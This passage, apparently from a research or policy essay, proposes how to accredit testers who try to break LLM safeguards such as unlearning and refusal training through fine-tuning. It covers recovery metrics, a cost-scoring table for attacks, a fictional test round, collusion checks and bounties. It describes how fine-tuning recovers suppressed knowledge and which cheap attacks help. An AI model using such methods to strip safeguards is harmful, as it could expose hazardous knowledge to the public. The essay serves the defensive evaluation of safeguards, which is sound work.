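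The second route is to remove every trace of the information. Rosati and colleagues show with a tiny example why this isn't enough. Suppose a model has a single weight, *a*, and answers *ax* when the input *x* is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is *x*. If *a* = 0, the model always answers 0 and reveals nothing. Its training loss is

½(*a* − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, after which every answer is correct. The model contained no information about the answer but could learn it in a single step.

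The birthday control is the closest substitute for an unbreakable item. No attack can extract a random birthday from weights that were never trained on it, so the correct verdict is certain. But the control has no safeguard, and a tester's results on it can't show that any real safeguard is secure.

### When an item counts as broken

A tester should get credit for a breakable item only if it recovers the suppressed ability, keeps the model useful and stays within the budget. For invented facts, the organizer can measure recovery on the birthdays it kept back:

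share recovered = (score after the attack − control's score) / (score before suppression − control's score).

In Deeb and Roger's experiment, this is (83 − 31)/(98 − 31), or 78%. A reasonable pass mark is 50%, which corresponds to a score of about 65%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also measures recovered knowledge using facts kept out of the attack.

Real knowledge is harder to divide into unrelated parts, but the organizer can let testers train on one subject and score them on another. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on biology questions could recover suppressed knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. For refusal safeguards, the organizer would use a harm score instead.

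The result can depend on how the organizer scores the model's answers. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks restored the original score when scoring used the answer letter the model preferred, but often not when it used the text of the answers. The organizer should require recovery on both measures.

To check that attacked models remain useful, the organizer could adopt the limit that Hossain and colleagues used, a loss of no more than a tenth of the model's MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, the most harmful version of one model in their study fell from 59% to 18%. But meeting the limit doesn't show that a model is useful if the safeguard had already ruined it. The TAR model in their study scored about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the unprotected version, so the limit would allow it to lose less than two points.

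A damaged model can also produce a false success. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose score on suppressed knowledge rose by 17 points after fine-tuning, while its general score rose from 26% to 55%. The fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model, so the targeted knowledge improved too. The organizer should reject any item that lost more than a tenth of its usefulness when the safeguard was added.

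### A cost scale for fine-tuning attacks

The attack-potential scores used for smart cards can be adapted to fine-tuning with five factors. The adapted score counts only the effort of working out an attack, because anyone can download a model that somebody else has broken.

| Factor | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Under $100 | $100–$1,000 | $1,000–$10,000 | Over $10,000 |
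| Data | Public or free | Under $1,000 to make | $1,000–$10,000 to make | Over $10,000 to make |
| Skill | Can run published code | Can adapt a published attack | Can combine several attacks | Can invent a new method |
| Knowledge of the defense | None, or public | Unpublished description | Developer's training code | Developer's training data or original weights |
| Time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Longer |

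Data needs its own row because it may cost far more than computing. The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. The researchers used an existing set of documents, but they note that making the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000. The same attack could therefore score 0 or 6 points for data, depending on whether the attacker can get suitable text.

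The computing cost has to include failed runs. If a tester tries 40 settings at $5 each and only one works, the attack cost $200. As with smart cards, readers can't tell from the total score what kind of attacker it describes, so the report should list the five scores separately.

### An illustrative round

Suppose an organizer sends 25 models to each of three fictional testers, Ashdown, Brimley and Corrie. Six of the models contain published safeguards, rebuilt on new base models. Fourteen learned a set of birthdays and then suppressed them, seven lightly and seven deeply. The other five are controls that learned and then suppressed a different set of birthdays, so that their weights have a similar history.

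For each birthday model, the tester gets 600 birthdays and the organizer keeps 200. The budget is $500 of computing and three working days per model, or $12,500 and 75 working days in all. The tester returns the altered weights, a log of every run and a verdict. Before the test, the organizer breaks all 20 breakable models within the same budget and uses its cheapest successful attack on each as the reference for cost.

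| | Ashdown | Brimley | Corrie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable models reported broken, out of 20 | 18 | 13 | 20 |
| Breaks the organizer confirmed | 18 (90%) | 13 (65%) | 9 (45%) |
| 95% lower bound on the detection rate | 72% | 44% | 26% |
| Confirmed: published safeguards, out of 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Confirmed: lightly suppressed, out of 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Confirmed: deeply suppressed, out of 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
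| Controls reported broken, out of 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Median cost of a confirmed break, relative to the reference attack | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 3.1 times |

Corrie reported all 25 models as broken. When the organizer rescored the weights, it found that ten of the breakable models could give the birthdays Corrie had trained on but not the ones held back, and that one attack had left the model useless. The five controls had never contained the birthdays, so Corrie's training must have taught them the birthdays it reported as recovered.

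The cost figure that makes Brimley look efficient covers only the attacks that worked. According to its logs, Brimley gave up on most of the deeply suppressed models after using less than a third of the budget. Requiring testers to use the whole budget before reporting "not broken" might improve Brimley's score considerably.

Because the testers attacked the same models, the organizer can compare their results model by model. Ashdown broke five models that Brimley missed, and Brimley broke none that Ashdown missed. If the two were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would still occur about one time in 16. Ashdown is probably better, but one round isn't enough to be sure.

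Five controls are enough to catch a tester that always confuses teaching with recovery, but they are much less reliable for catching one that does so occasionally. A tester that wrongly reports 20% of controls as broken would still get all five right about a third of the time.

### What each tester could claim

Ashdown could be accredited to test the kinds of refusal and knowledge safeguards included in the round, on models of similar size and within the same budget. Its certificate should state the result for each kind, including the five out of seven for deep suppression. It should not say that models which survive Ashdown's attacks are secure. If 90% of submitted safeguards are breakable and Ashdown detects 90% of those, a safeguard it fails to break still has a 47% chance of being breakable. If Ashdown detects only 72% of them, the lower bound for its detection rate, that chance rises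 to 72%.

Brimley could be accredited for published safeguards and light suppression. If Brimley reports a break in a deeply suppressed model, a certifier could still accept it, since others can check it. But the certifier should give very little weight to Brimley's "not broken" verdicts on such models. Corrie shouldn't be accredited until it has corrected its scoring and passed a new round with fresh facts.

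### Leaked answers and rehearsed attacks

The organizer could give each tester models built in the same way but with different birthdays, rather than sending every tester identical weights. It could use its reference attacks to confirm that the models are about equally difficult. Using different birthdays would help it detect collusion. If the model Brimley returns outputs birthdays that the organizer gave only to Ashdown, the two have shared data. The check wouldn't catch a tester that only told another which attack worked, so all testers should work during the same few weeks.

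Testers may also train for the test by building their own birthday models and practicing until they can break them. This is useful if they learn to search widely, but not if they learn the organizer's usual method of suppression. Each round should therefore include at least one kind of safeguard that hasn't appeared before, and the organizer should report results for new kinds separately.

### Invented facts and real knowledge

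Deeb and Roger warn that invented facts can make suppression look more robust than it is. Their attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge the models had acquired in their main training, but less than 35% for invented birthdays after two of the three suppression methods. A tester that fails on birthdays might therefore succeed on hazardous biology. The reverse could also happen, because real knowledge is spread over many related facts and may need different training data.

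The organizer can reduce this problem by adding invented facts before the main training is finished. In *Deep Ignorance*, the last stage used 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. An organizer that started from one shared model and repeated only that stage would need about 1,400 processor-hours for each new item, compared with roughly 15,600 for a full run. The organizer could also suppress harmless real knowledge, such as the dates of historical events, which Deeb and Roger used in another experiment. Before relying on either kind of item, the organizer should check that testers who do well on it also do well on published safeguards for hazardous knowledge.

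### New attacks and old items

Rescaling the weights takes little compute and might make some slow-learning models much easier to attack. When the organizer retests its items before each round, it should retire any that new attacks like this have made too easy.

The organizer could then publish the retired models and their birthdays. New testers could practice on the models, and researchers could check the organizer's labels. Since the facts are harmless, publishing the weights would give nobody dangerous knowledge. A detailed account of the successful attack might still help people break real safeguards, so the organizer may want to withhold it.

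### The organizer's own attacks set the ceiling

The organizer can label a model breakable only if it knows a way to break it. The test therefore measures how often testers find the weaknesses that the organizer already knows about. Suppose the organizer can break 80% of the safeguards that the best attackers can break. A tester that detects 90% of those but only 20% of the rest has a true detection rate of

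0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%.

The test would report 90%, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

One remedy is to buy items from outside groups that have each found a different weakness and kept it secret. Another is to use the two-halves construction to make models in which the organizer can prove that the facts remain but can't recover them by fine-tuning. The organizer shouldn't penalize testers for missing these items, because recovering the facts by fine-tuning may be impossible within the budget. But a tester that succeeds has shown more skill than the organizer, and its method should become a reference attack in the next round.

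The organizer should also invite testers to challenge its labels, and should pay them for any successful attack it missed. If testers regularly find attacks that need fewer resources than the reference attacks, the organizer is no longer qualified to rank the testers.

### Disguised items and renewal

To check a tester's routine work, the organizer can disguise some items as ordinary jobs. An early version of a real model, with a safeguard the organizer has privately broken, suits this better than a birthday model, because no customer would pay to protect the birthdays of fictional people.

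Suppose the organizer sends four disguised items each accreditation period and reassesses any tester that misses two or more. A tester that still detects 90% of breakable safeguards would face an unnecessary reassessment about 5% of the time. A tester whose detection rate has dropped to 50% in routine work would be reassessed about 69% of the time.

Accreditation should last a year, and testers should have to pass a round with new items to renew it. The organizer can combine results from several years if the tester's staff and methods haven't changed much. If Ashdown broke 55 of 60 models over three rounds, the lower bound on its detection rate would rise from 72% to 83%.

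### Bounties and withdrawal

A developer could also offer a reward to outsiders who break a model that an accredited tester has failed to break. Before releasing the real model, it could publish a harmless copy in which the same safeguard is applied to invented facts, since it can't safely give outsiders the weights of a model that might help someone make a weapon. A successful attack would be a good reason to delay the release. An unclaimed reward would be weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because skilled attackers may not have tried and the invented facts may be harder to recover than real knowledge.

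When outsiders break a model that a tester has passed, the certifier should suspend the model's certificate at once. Whether the tester should also lose its accreditation depends on the cause. The tester is at fault if a known method within its scope would have broken the model within the test's budget. It isn't at fault if the method was unpublished at the time of the test or outside its scope, though it should add the method to its search if its scope allows.

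Withdrawing accreditation after a single miss would be too harsh. If developers submit 100 safeguards, 90 of them breakable, a tester with a 90% detection rate will break 81 and report 19 as not broken. Nine of those 19 are breakable, and outsiders may eventually break all nine. A tester that feared losing its accreditation over any one of these misses might avoid difficult jobs.

After a first miss, the accreditation body should examine the tester's logs and have the tester repeat its recent work on similar safeguards. It should withdraw accreditation for that kind of safeguard if the tester skipped part of its stated search, or if it missed clearly more than expected from its measured detection rate. If the tester falsified its logs, the body should withdraw accreditation for every kind of safeguard.
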